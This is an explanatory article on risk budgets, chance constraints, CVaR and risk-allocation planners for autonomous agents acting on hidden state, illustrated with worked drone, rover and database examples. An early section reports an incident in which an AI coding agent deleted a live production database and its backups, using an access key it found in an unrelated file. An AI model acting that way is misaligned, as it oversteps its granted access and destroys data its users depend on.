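# Situation-Dependent Risk Budgets for Autonomous Agents Acting Under Partial Observability

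## What is a risk budget, and why does incomplete information matter to it?

A risk budget is a limit on the total risk that an agent may take over a task or a period, and it shrinks as the agent takes risk. An agent here is any machine or program that chooses actions step by step to reach a goal, such as a delivery drone, a driverless truck, or a program that looks after a company's servers. An outcome that the agent must avoid, such as a collision or permanent data loss, is called a failure event.

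A risk budget is a small, stated amount of risk that designers accept in advance and that the agent takes where it brings the most benefit. Requiring that failures never happen would rule out almost anything useful, because almost every useful action carries some chance of failure. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose only goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Requiring only good results on average would allow too much risk, and Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that the car doesn't crash on average.

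A risk budget differs from a money budget because a shopper can see the price of an item before paying, whereas the risk of an action is a probability that depends on what the agent knows at the time. Deleting a database is routine if it is a test copy and disastrous if customers are using it. If the agent cannot tell which it is, the risk of deleting it lies somewhere in between, and one new piece of information can make that risk many times larger or smaller.

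### Acting on a hidden state

The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) builds it from a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a set of observations, and probabilities that connect them. At each step, the world is in some state s that the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a and collects a reward. The world then moves to a new state s' with probability T(s, a, s'), which depends only on the current state and the action (hence "Markov"), and the agent receives an observation o with probability Z(s', a, o).

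Since the agent cannot see the state, it works with a belief: a probability distribution b over all the states the world might be in. After each observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b'(s') ∝ Z(s', a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action just taken. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to one. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every belief the agent might hold.

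The model still needs a definition of failure. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024), a planning algorithm for safety-critical tasks, marks certain pairs of state and action as failures. The same action can therefore be a failure in one state and not in another, as when deleting a database is a failure only if the database is live. The chance that an action fails at the current step is then the total probability the agent assigns to the states where that action counts as a failure.

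### The database example

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies mostly on the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting stored data, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The data belonged to the live database, and the deletion also removed the backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied in part, "I guessed instead of verifying." A language model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of what happened inside it, but Crane also mentions no check. The cloud provider, Railway, says it restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production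 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless lists a 30-hour outage.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database that is live with probability 0.1, and we want to know the value of checking first. The check gives the right answer 90% of the time. It does not alter the database, so the transition term T drops out of the belief update and only the observation changes the agent's belief.

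Out of 1,000 such situations, the database is live in 100, and the check wrongly returns "test copy" in 10 of those. In the other 900 the database is a test copy, and the check correctly returns "test copy" in 810. So the agent sees "test copy" 820 times, and in 10 of these the database is live. That result therefore lowers the probability of a live database from 10% to about 1.2%. The check returns "live" in the remaining 180 situations and is right in 90 of them, so that result raises the probability to 50%.

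Suppose the agent's limit on the probability of destroying live data is 2%. It may not delete before the check, but it may delete if the result is "test copy" and not if the result is "live". The check lets the agent act only in the safer cases. It doesn't make the databases safer overall, since the risks after the two results average out to the original 10% (0.82 × 1.2% + 0.18 × 50%). An agent that deletes only after "test copy" destroys live data in 10 of the 1,000 situations. The probability is 1% as judged before the check and 1.2% as judged after a result of "test copy". Both figures are correct, so a limit has to specify when the probability is judged.

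Whether the check is useful depends on its accuracy. If it were right only 80% of the time, the answer "test copy" would leave a 2.7% chance (0.02/0.74) that the answer is wrong, and the agent could not delete after either answer without more evidence. A second 90% check that also returned "test copy" would lower the 1.2% to about 0.14%, provided that the two checks err independently, which they would not if both read the same wrong label.

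### Four ways to state the limit

The 2% limit above applies to a probability, which suits cases where data is either lost or not. But many losses vary in size, and there are several ways to limit them. Suppose an action leads to no loss with probability 0.90, a loss of 10 (in thousands of dollars, say) with probability 0.09, and a loss of 100 with probability 0.01.

An expected-cost constraint requires that a policy's average total cost not exceed a stated limit. Here the average is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9. Ho and colleagues illustrate this kind of limit with a rover that must get through a cave. Rocky ground would damage its wheels at a cost of 10, and its expected cost may not exceed 5. If the rover believes a tunnel has a 50% chance of being rocky, the expected cost is exactly 5 and the tunnel is acceptable. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, so a reading of "rocky" raises that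 probability to 80% and the expected cost to 8, which exceeds the limit even though the tunnel itself hasn't changed.

A chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay at or below a stated limit. That probability depends on which outcomes the designers count as failure. With a 2% limit, the action is allowed if only the loss of 100 counts, since its probability is 1%, but not if any loss counts, since the probability is then 10%.

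Value at risk (VaR) fixes a probability and gives the corresponding loss. The 95% VaR is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. The loss exceeds 0 with probability 10%, which is above the 5% limit, and exceeds 10 with probability 1%, so the 95% VaR is 10. A ceiling on VaR is therefore equivalent to a chance constraint. Requiring a 95% VaR of at most 10 means requiring that the chance of losing more than 10 be at most 5%.

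Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst chosen fraction of outcomes, and that fraction is the risk level. For the worst 5% in the example, one percentage point is the loss of 100 and the other four are losses of 10:

CVaR = (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 28

Textbooks often define CVaR more loosely as the average of all losses at or above VaR. That gives 19 here, because it includes all 9% of cases with a loss of 10, although only four percentage points of them belong to the worst 5%. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that the loose definition works only for continuous distributions. When many cases share the loss at the boundary, one has to count only enough of them to make up the chosen worst fraction. The general formula in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a 2024 survey by Akella, Dixit and colleagues,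 does this automatically. For a risk level β, CVaR is the minimum over all numbers z of z + E[max(0, L − z)]/β, where L is the loss and E the average. At z = 10 this comes to 10 + (0.01 × 90)/0.05, which is again 28.

The differences show up when the rare loss gets worse. Leave the probabilities alone and raise the worst loss from 100 to 10,000:

| Measure | Worst loss 100 | Worst loss 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
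| Expected cost | 1.9 | 100.9 |
| Probability of the worst loss | 1% | 1% |
| 95% VaR | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 28 | 2,008 |

The chance constraint and VaR do not change. Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example, in which one plan has a 20% chance of losing ten billion and the other never loses more than 3. An agent that minimises VaR picks the first plan because its loss is 0.01 lower at the one point of the distribution that VaR measures, while an agent that minimises CVaR picks the second.

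VaR is also unreliable when risks are added together. Suppose two independent actions each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, but together they have a 7.8% chance of some loss, so their joint VaR is 100. An auditor who approved each action separately using VaR would have seen no risk in either. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs. Bank regulators faced a similar choice, and Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014.

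The average loss rises when the catastrophe gets worse, but a rare catastrophe and a steady small loss can have the same average. Losing 1.9 every time has the same average loss as the original example. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for limiting the tail of the losses in software agents, most of whose actions are harmless.

CVaR isn't always the right choice. For a yes-or-no failure such as a collision, a chance constraint is enough and much easier to explain. CVaR also depends heavily on estimates of rare losses, which are the hardest to get because an agent has the least data on them. In the example, the entry "100 with probability 0.01" contributes 20 of the total CVaR of 28. If the true probability were 0.02, the CVaR would be 46.

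### Three senses of "situation-dependent"

A limit on risk can depend on the situation in three senses, which are easy to confuse because each leads an agent to take more risk at some times than at others.

The remaining budget shrinks as the agent uses it. Suppose the 2% limit covers a whole working session. A deletion after the answer "test copy" uses 1.2 percentage points and leaves 0.8, so a second deletion on equally good evidence would exceed the budget, even though it is no more dangerous than the first. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a self-driving truck. The planner subtracts the risk of each action from a "dynamic risk budget", and the truck makes an emergency stop when too little remains for any ordinary plan. Ho and colleagues reduce a bound on expected cost in the same way, and Pan and colleagues do so for a software agent.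 These planning methods need an estimate of execution risk, the probability of a failure event between now and the end of the task.

The size of the budget can also depend on what is at stake. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, imagine an underwater vehicle that collects samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Under a strict fixed limit it stays away from obstacles even when the most interesting samples lie beside them. Under a loose one it skirts the obstacles for samples that are barely better. So they let the limit vary with the reward:

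probability of failure ≤ Δ(expected reward)

The function Δ never falls as the expected reward rises, but it flattens out, so a more valuable mission may carry more risk, though each further gain in reward raises the allowed risk by less. The method is again a planner that searches through possible sequences of actions, and it assumes that the agent can see the state. Ayton and Williams point out that a good prospect on one branch of the plan loosens the limit on another branch that has little to do with it. The expected reward is the planner's own forecast, so an over-optimistic forecast also loosens the limit. Whether a rational agent would work to a limit at all, fixed or sliding, is a separate dispute.

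Finally, the agent's caution can depend on how unsure it is. This is mostly studied in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) train simulated walking robots that judge actions by CVaR, with the risk level set by a measure u of how unfamiliar the current state is. The robot considers only the worst fraction e^(−u) of outcomes. At u = 0 that is all of them, so the robot goes by the average; at u = 3 it is the worst 5%. They report up to seven times fewer failures than with fixed risk levels. According to Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, designers of navigation agents more often adjust the level by hand or tie it to a sensor signal.

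In the database example, the agent did not know whether the database was live, but it knew the odds were 10% and that its check was right nine times in ten. Schubert and colleagues use a signal for a different kind of uncertainty. It rises when a state is unlike those the robot met in training, which is also when the robot has least reason to trust any odds it has learned. But their method keeps no running total of the risks taken, so on familiar ground the robot takes the same chances no matter how many it has already taken during the task.

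## How can one limit on total risk be divided among the steps of a plan?

A risk budget covers a whole task, but an agent acts one step at a time, and no step has a natural share of the total. Giving every step the same small limit and ignoring the total works badly on long tasks. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, distinguish a limit on the chance that a racing car hits the wall at a given moment from a limit on the chance that it hits the wall at any point in the race. The second, which they call a joint chance constraint, is the one an operator would naturally ask for.

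A joint constraint is hard to handle because the steps depend on one another. A gust that pushes a drone towards a wall leaves it near the wall a moment later, so a failure at one step changes the odds at the next. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) gives this correlation over time as the reason a limit for a whole mission is not simply the sum of limits for its stages. An exact calculation would have to integrate over every possible combination of outcomes across the steps, and no general formula exists for that integral.

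Most planners get around the problem with Boole's inequality. If F₁, F₂, …, F_n are the possible failures, then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_n) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_n)

The sum counts a case twice when two failures happen together, so it can overestimate the total risk but never underestimate it. A risk allocation divides the total limit Δ among the steps, giving each step i a limit δ_i so that the δ_i add up to Δ. A plan that respects every step limit has a total chance of failure of at most Δ, however the failures are correlated. The inequality doesn't determine which division to choose, and the choice can matter a great deal.

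### Why equal shares waste risk

Suppose a delivery drone's total crash risk is limited to 1%, and it can take two shortcuts. Flying through a narrow gap saves 60 seconds at a risk of 0.8%. Later, on an open stretch, it can save 5 seconds at a risk of 0.5%, or 4 seconds at a risk of 0.2%. If it takes neither shortcut, the added risk is negligible.

If the 1% risk budget is split equally between the two shortcuts, each gets 0.5%. That is too little for the gap, so the drone saves only 5 seconds and half the budget goes unused. If the gap gets 0.8% and the open stretch gets 0.2%, the drone flies through the gap, takes the milder option on the open stretch, and saves 64 seconds. Both plans keep the total risk at or below 1%.

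Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, make the same point with a racing car whose chance of a crash must stay below 0.1%. The driver keeps a safety margin between the planned path and the wall. A uniform margin satisfies the limit, but a good driver narrows it at the corner, where that shortens the path, and widens it on the straight, where driving closer to the wall gains nothing.

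### Moving unused risk to where it helps

To do this automatically, a planner has to convert each step's share of the risk into a margin. Ono and Williams assume that position errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a known spread, so each share corresponds to one margin. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, a step with a share of 0.01% needs a margin of 37 cm, and a step with 0.1% needs 31 cm. The extra 0.09 percentage points reduce the margin by 6 cm. Another 0.09 points would reduce it by only 2 cm more, so extra risk reduces the margin most when a step's share is very small.

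Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, starts from equal shares and improves them in rounds:

1. Find the cheapest plan that respects the current margins.
2. Sort the constraints into those that bind, where the plan runs right up to the margin, and those with slack, where it stays further away than it has to.
3. For each slack constraint, calculate the risk that the plan really takes there, and lower the share part of the way towards that figure.
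4. Add up the risk this frees and divide it equally among the binding constraints.
5. Plan again, and stop when the cost no longer improves, or when all the constraints bind or none do.

Suppose a plan has four steps and a total risk limit of 1%, so each step starts with a share of 0.25%. The plan uses its full share at the second step, a corner, but only 0.01% at each of the others. In the first round, the algorithm moves each of the other three shares roughly 30% of the way towards the risk taken at that step, which lowers it to 0.178%. This frees 0.216 percentage points for the corner, raising its share to 0.466% and keeping the total at 1%.

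No round can make the plan worse. The old plan is still allowed after step 3, because the algorithm never cuts a share below the risk the plan takes at that point, and step 4 only allows more plans. But the algorithm may stop too early, because when every constraint binds it has no slack to redistribute, even if a different division would be better. Ono and Williams do not guarantee that it finds the best allocation.

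They tested it on 237 randomly generated control problems, each with ten time steps, two boundaries and a 5% limit on total risk. One of the older methods in the comparison, ellipsoidal relaxation, replaces the joint constraint with a very cautious bound. Another, particle control, plans against a large sample of simulated disturbances. The cost is the total control effort. The last column comes from simulating each plan 10,000 times.

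| Method | Average cost | Computing time | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 3.78% |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.001% |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 2.81% |

The cautious bound kept the risk several thousand times below the operator's limit, at almost four times the cost. Particle control came close to the new method on cost but took over 600 times as long, and it cannot guarantee from a finite sample that the plan meets the limit.

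### Choosing between routes

Iterative risk allocation fails on the drone example. Under equal shares, the drone goes around the gap and takes no risk there, so the algorithm moves part of the gap's share to the open stretch. But the drone has no use for more than 0.5% on the open stretch, so neither constraint binds and the algorithm stops with 5 seconds saved.

The drone must go either through the gap or around it, so giving the gap a slightly larger share of the risk doesn't help until that share reaches 0.8%. Ono and Williams's theory covers linear systems in which the permitted region has no holes, so a small change in the shares produces a small change in the plan. Obstacles break that condition because a vehicle has to pass them on one side or the other.

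The p-Sulu planner, which Ono, Williams and Blackmore built for aircraft and spacecraft, avoids obstacles by choosing, for each obstacle and time step, one side on which the vehicle must stay. Fixing all the sides leaves an ordinary risk allocation problem, with no holes in the allowed region. The planner searches the combinations of sides by branch and bound. It quickly calculates a lower limit on the quantity being minimized for a whole group of combinations, and drops the group if that limit is worse than the best plan found so far. It uses another branch-and-bound search to choose the plan's timing.

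The planner also accepts separate budgets for separate kinds of failure. In one example, a passenger flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts and wants to spend time over a scenic area on the way. The chance of missing one of these goals must stay below 1%, while the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must stay below 0.0001%. With a single pooled budget, the planner could use the allowance for a missed view to fly closer to the storm.

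Searching over combinations takes a lot of computation. In *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots*, Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2019) note that the computation p-Sulu needs grows exponentially in complicated three-dimensional environments or with several vehicles. Their planner is for robot arms, which can have seven joints. It keeps the idea of risk allocation but estimates the chance of collision by sampling or with a trained neural network.

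### Spending the whole budget

Optimising the allocation also changes how much risk the agent actually takes. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) simulates a 300 kg spacecraft that must stay inside another spacecraft's field of view while approaching it in orbit. Over the manoeuvre's 15 four-second steps, the chance of ever leaving the field of view may not exceed 3%. The controller plans both the average path and the spread of possible paths around it.

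The true chance of failure was 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998%, almost exactly the limit, with iterative risk allocation. The optimised plan gave most of the risk to the two boundaries the spacecraft flew close to, and very little to the other two.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras count this as an improvement, since a controller that takes a 1.23% risk when the designers have accepted 3% is more cautious than it needs to be. But the optimiser more than doubled the chance of failure for only a slight reduction in the quantity it was minimising, because nothing in the problem rewarded it for staying below the limit. A designer who chose 3% as an outer bound, expecting the real risk to be lower, would get a more dangerous spacecraft by switching to the better algorithm. Whether an agent should instead weigh each gain against a penalty for failure is a question of rational choice, discussed later.

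### Putting a price on risk

A planner can also use a penalty on risk to stay within a fixed limit. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) uses one to extend dynamic programming, a standard method that works backwards from the last step to find the best action for every state the agent might be in. The result is a policy rather than a fixed plan, so a spacecraft blown off course by a gust can look up what to do from its new position.

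Dynamic programming needs quantities that add up from step to step, and the probability of any failure does not. The expected number of steps at which the agent is in a forbidden state does add up, and by Boole's inequality it is never smaller than the probability of any failure. So the method limits that number to Δ. It then moves the limit into the cost and looks for the policy that minimises

expected cost + λ × (expected number of failed steps)

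The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of risk. When λ is zero, the risk of failure doesn't affect the choice of policy. As λ increases, the risk of the best policy falls or stays the same. The algorithm tries a value of λ, solves the whole problem, compares the resulting risk with the limit Δ, and adjusts λ. It typically settles within 10 to 30 rounds.

In the drone example, flying through the gap saves 60 seconds for 0.8 percentage points of risk, or 75 seconds per point. On the open stretch, the first 0.2 points save 4 seconds, or 20 per point, and the next 0.3 points save one more second, or about 3 per point. If the drone accepts added risk only when it saves at least 10 seconds per point, it flies through the gap and takes only the first 0.2 points on the open stretch. The total risk is then exactly 1%, and the drone saves 64 seconds. Because the same threshold applies at every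 step, nobody has to divide the budget among the steps beforehand.

A fixed penalty on risk can miss good plans when the available options differ by large amounts of risk. If the drone's limit is lowered to 0.7%, any penalty below 75 seconds per percentage point leads it to choose the gap, which breaks the limit, and any penalty above 75 leads it to take no risk at all. It therefore misses a plan within the limit that saves 5 seconds on the open stretch at a risk of 0.5%. Ono, Pavone and colleagues derive bounds on how far their solution can fall short of the best one.

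Space missions suit the method because operators already state their requirements as probabilities. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, controllers decided whether a course correction was needed by checking whether the chance of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Controllers cannot step in during a landing because signals take too long to arrive. When Curiosity landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and the signal delay was 14 minutes. A policy worked out in advance fits in a look-up table that even a slow onboard computer can use.

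Ono, Pavone and colleagues tested the algorithm on a path-planning problem, a lunar landing, and a Mars entry, descent and landing. The Mars simulations used real terrain data, with four million possible states at each time step. The researchers report that the algorithm could handle problems of this size and that its plans were only slightly more cautious than the limit required.

### When failures overlap

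Boole's inequality adds more caution the more often failures occur together. Ono, Williams and Blackmore work out the extremes. If no two failures can happen in the same run, the sum is exact and the agent can use its whole budget. If all n failures always happen together, the true risk is only Δ/n, so a plan with 20 steps and a 1% limit would run a risk of 0.05%. For independent failures and a 1% limit, they put the true risk at about 0.99%, though it is actually at least 0.995%.

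They expect most practical problems to lie near the favourable end, because hitting one obstacle rarely means hitting another. That depends on the length of the planner's time steps. A car that drifts into a wall may still be in the wall a tenth of a second later, so a planner with steps that short counts the crash more than once. A shared cause of failures, such as a badly calibrated sensor, also leads to overcounting. In all these cases the guarantee still holds, and the agent loses only performance. Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation*, suggest sharper inequalities as future work.

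### When the odds are unknown

An error in the assumed distribution is more serious because it can make the guarantee fail. Iterative risk allocation, p-Sulu and the spacecraft controller all assume Gaussian noise of known size. Chance-constrained dynamic programming allows other distributions, but the planner must know the distribution and the agent must observe its state exactly. If large errors are more common than the assumed distribution implies, each share understates the risk at its step, and so does the total.

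Ekenberg and colleagues assume only that the planner knows the mean and the spread of the errors, and plan for the worst distribution that fits them. This requires much larger margins. For a share δ of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the Gaussian margin was 31 cm, while their formula, √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, gives 3.16 metres. It therefore matters much more that no risk is wasted on steps that don't need it, so they reverse the usual order. Their planner first draws a candidate path, then calculates the smallest share each obstacle needs at each step, and finally checks whether the shares fit within the total. They prove that this test accepts every path that passes with equal shares, as well as some that don't.

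Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, measure how wrong the planner's model is, so they don't need a known distribution. They sample 100 practice problems with different obstacles, starts and goals. For each problem, they make ten plans with an approximate model of the robot, run them on the true system, and record the largest distance between a planned path and the actual one. For a 90% guarantee, they use the 91st smallest of the 100 distances as the margin. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that margin, and plans as if the approximate model were correct.

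This statistical technique, conformal prediction, turns a set of past errors into a bound on the next one. It works for errors of any distribution, provided that new problems come from the same source as the practice ones. It doesn't require Boole's inequality, because each recorded distance is already the worst over a whole path. But it gives every step the same margin, as wide at the corner as on the straight, so it loses the advantage of unequal shares.

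In simulation, Natraj and colleagues flew a quadrotor drone under random disturbances, using a neural network as its approximate model. With a target of 90%, all the plans the planner returned reached the goal without a collision, compared with about 55% of plans made without the margin. With a higher target, the planner more often found no plan. Lower failure limits require more practice problems. With 100, the method can guarantee at most about 99% success, and a 0.1% failure limit like the racing car's would require at least 999.

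Natraj and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average across planning problems, not for each one. If nine problems in ten are easy and the robot never fails on them, it can fail every time on the tenth, in a cluttered space, and still meet a 90% target. The average also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan. If it finds one only half the time, up to 20% of the plans the robot carries out could fail without breaking a 90% guarantee.

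## How can an agent estimate its chance of failure when the state is hidden?

Before a planner can divide a risk budget among steps, it must estimate the risk of each step. The planners described so far estimate this from the size of the robot's errors. When the state is hidden, the risk of a later step also depends on what the agent will have observed by then, including that it hasn't failed yet. For example, a robot that has crossed the same floor forty times has good evidence that the floor will hold.

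### Execution risk

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive a formula for execution risk that takes this evidence into account. Write er(b) for the execution risk at belief b, and r(b) for the chance that the agent fails at the current step. To get through the task, the agent must survive the current step and then survive all the rest:

1 − er(b) = (1 − r(b)) × (chance of surviving the rest, given survival now)

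Rearranging gives the risk now, plus the chance of surviving now times the expected later risk:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σ_o P(o) · er(b_o)

The sum runs over the observations o that the agent might receive next, and b_o is its belief after receiving o. At the last step er(b) equals r(b), so a planner can start there and work backwards.

The planner must calculate both P(o) and b_o on the assumption that the agent has survived. It first sets the probability of every failed state to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, then applies the action and Bayes' rule (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023, *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*). A planner that skips this correction carries failed states forward and may count their failures again.

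The correction matters only because the state is hidden. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves the same formula for an agent that sees the state. That agent doesn't need to adjust the later risk, because it already knows the state and learns nothing more about it by surviving.

### A hazard that may not be there

Suppose a robot must cross a floor in 20 steps. The floor is weak with probability 0.5. A weak floor gives way at each step with probability 0.2, and a sound floor never gives way. A weak floor holds for all 20 steps with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%, so the robot's execution risk is 0.5 × 99%, or about 49%. Even on a longer crossing, the risk could not exceed 50%, the probability that the floor is weak.

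From the starting point, each of the 20 steps appears to have a 10% chance of failure. A planner that treats the steps as independent estimates the total risk as 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Boole's inequality adds up the risks of the steps, which gives a useless upper bound of 200%.

The recursion gives the right answer because the belief changes after each step. Out of 1,000 such floors, 500 are weak. At the first step, 400 of the weak floors and all 500 sound ones hold. If the floor holds, the probability that it is weak falls from 50% to 44% (400/900), and the risk of the second step is 8.9%. If it keeps holding, the risk falls to 1.9% at the eleventh step and 0.3% at the twentieth.

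The relative error is even larger when the hazard is unlikely. If the floor is weak with probability 0.01, the true risk of the crossing is 0.99%, but a planner that assumes independence calculates 3.9%. With a 1% limit, the planner would refuse a crossing that the budget allows.

Assuming independence can also make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose exactly one of ten panels will give way, each is equally likely to be the weak one, and the robot must step on all ten. Viewed from the start, each step again has a 10% chance of failure, and treating the steps as independent gives a total risk of 65%, but the true risk is 100%. Each panel that holds makes the remaining ones more likely to fail. The recursion handles both cases, provided the model describes how the hazard persists.

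During the task, an agent can revise its belief in this way only if it would have noticed a failure. If a program could be corrupting files without triggering an error message, the absence of a message is not evidence that the files are intact.

### Cutting off branches that are too risky

A policy must cover every observation the agent might receive, so the number of beliefs to consider grows very quickly. With five actions and five possible observations per step, there are about 10^14 different histories after ten steps.

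Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO\*, avoids exploring most branches of the search tree. It uses an optimistic estimate of the reward to expand the most promising parts first. It also keeps an estimate of the execution risk that is never higher than the true risk. If that estimate exceeds the limit, the planner can discard the branch without exploring it further.

Suppose two steps remain, the risk limit is 5%, and an action carries a 1% risk now. The average risk at the last step can then be at most (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or 4.04%. Suppose also that the agent will next observe "clear" or "blocked" with equal probability. If the risk after "clear" is at least 2%, the risk after "blocked" can be at most 6.08%, since the two must average no more than 4.04%. If the planner finds that the risk after "blocked" is at least 7%, it drops the action.

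An action that passes this test may still break the limit, because the test uses optimistic estimates. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the planner must check every surviving action again. RAO\* makes these checks if it runs to completion, and Santana and colleagues report that it finds the best policy for a fixed number of steps. They demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and autonomous science missions.

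Stopping the search early is more of a problem, because the unfinished plan can look safer than it is. This can happen with the simplest risk estimate that Santana and colleagues suggest, which counts the risk from an unexplored state as zero. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which RAO\* stops before it reaches one of the states. The paper proposes an algorithm that keeps an upper bound on the risk instead. The algorithm simulates many possible futures, then solves a linear program on the part of the tree it has explored.

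*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) tested RAO\* in a driving simulator where the hidden state was the other drivers' intentions. In one test, the car had to turn left across an oncoming car that would either keep going or slow down to yield. With a 0.1% limit on the risk of a near collision, the planner completed all 1,000 turns safely, in 8.6 seconds on average. A planner that always considered both intentions equally likely was also safe but took 9.6 seconds. One that assumed the other driver would yield took 4.8 seconds, but only 57% of its turns were free of collisions.

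A thousand safe turns don't confirm that a 0.1% limit was met, since a true failure rate of 0.3% would still produce a clean record about one time in twenty. The risk estimate behind the limit also covered only the near future and excluded its rarest predicted events. In the same study's lane-change test, planning just two manoeuvres ahead among three other cars took 0.191 of the 0.2 seconds available. To save time, the planner ignored any predicted development with a probability below 0.0001, which removed about 90% of the possible states.

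### Learning to predict failure

ConstrainedZero, the planning algorithm by Moss and colleagues, learns to predict execution risk instead of calculating it by exhaustive search. It runs many simulated tasks and labels each step 1 if the run fails then or later, and 0 otherwise. A neural network learns to predict that label from the mean and spread of the belief. The same network predicts future reward and suggests promising actions. Because the labels come from complete runs, the predictions can reflect a persistent hazard like the weak floor.

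During a task, the planner uses the network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each time the search tries an action, it combines the chance p of failing now with the predicted chance p′ of failing later:

p + d(1 − p)p′

This has the same form as execution risk when the discount d is 1. But Moss and colleagues derive it by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent, and their search doesn't remove failed states from the next belief. On the weak floor, the estimated risk for two steps would be 19% instead of the true 18%, unless the agent observed that the floor had held. A discount below 1 gives later failures less weight, so the result can be lower than the true risk. The search averages these figures over all its visits to an action to get the risk estimate F(b, a).

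The simplest rule would be to allow an action only if F(b, a) is at most Δ₀, the designers' target. But sometimes no action passes. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate threshold Δ(b) for each belief. It starts at Δ₀ and changes each time the search updates an estimate:

- If F(b, a) > Δ(b), add η(1 − Δ₀) to the threshold.
- Otherwise, subtract ηΔ₀.

Here η is a step size. With a target of 1%, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease. The planner also keeps Δ(b) between the lowest and highest risk estimates among the actions it has tried. It then allows any action whose risk estimate is at most the larger of Δ(b) and Δ₀.

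Suppose the target is 1% and the available actions have estimated risks of 3%, 5% and 12%. A fixed 1% limit would forbid all three. The moving limit can't go below 3%, so at least one action stays available. If the risks were 0.2%, 0.5% and 8%, the moving limit couldn't go below 1%, so the two safer actions would always be allowed. But the rule would still let the limit rise above 1%, even though safe actions are available.

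The 1% is therefore a target that the agent may exceed. The rule comes from a statistical method called adaptive conformal inference. The rule's increases and decreases to the threshold cancel out when a share Δ₀ of the search's risk estimates lie above it, so the method's guarantee concerns how many estimates exceed the threshold, not how often the agent fails. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that planning with approximations may cause deviations from the target, and they cite their experiments instead of a guarantee.

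The algorithm was tested on three tasks. In the first, an agent on a line must stop near the origin, but it can see its position clearly only near a light some distance away. In the second, an aircraft must avoid another one. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground, and any leak counts as a failure. Each failure rate comes from 100 runs.

| Task | Target | Moving threshold | Fixed threshold |
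|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping near the origin | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Avoiding a collision | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The moving threshold leads to far fewer failures than the fixed one, which is surprising because it can only be looser. Moss and colleagues attribute this to the fixed version ignoring the outcomes of its actions. There may be another reason. In their implementation, the search multiplies the score of every forbidden action by zero, so if all actions are forbidden, they tie and the planner may take the most dangerous one. The moving threshold always allows the least risky action. If this is right, much of the benefit would come from having a sensible fallback when no action meets the limit.

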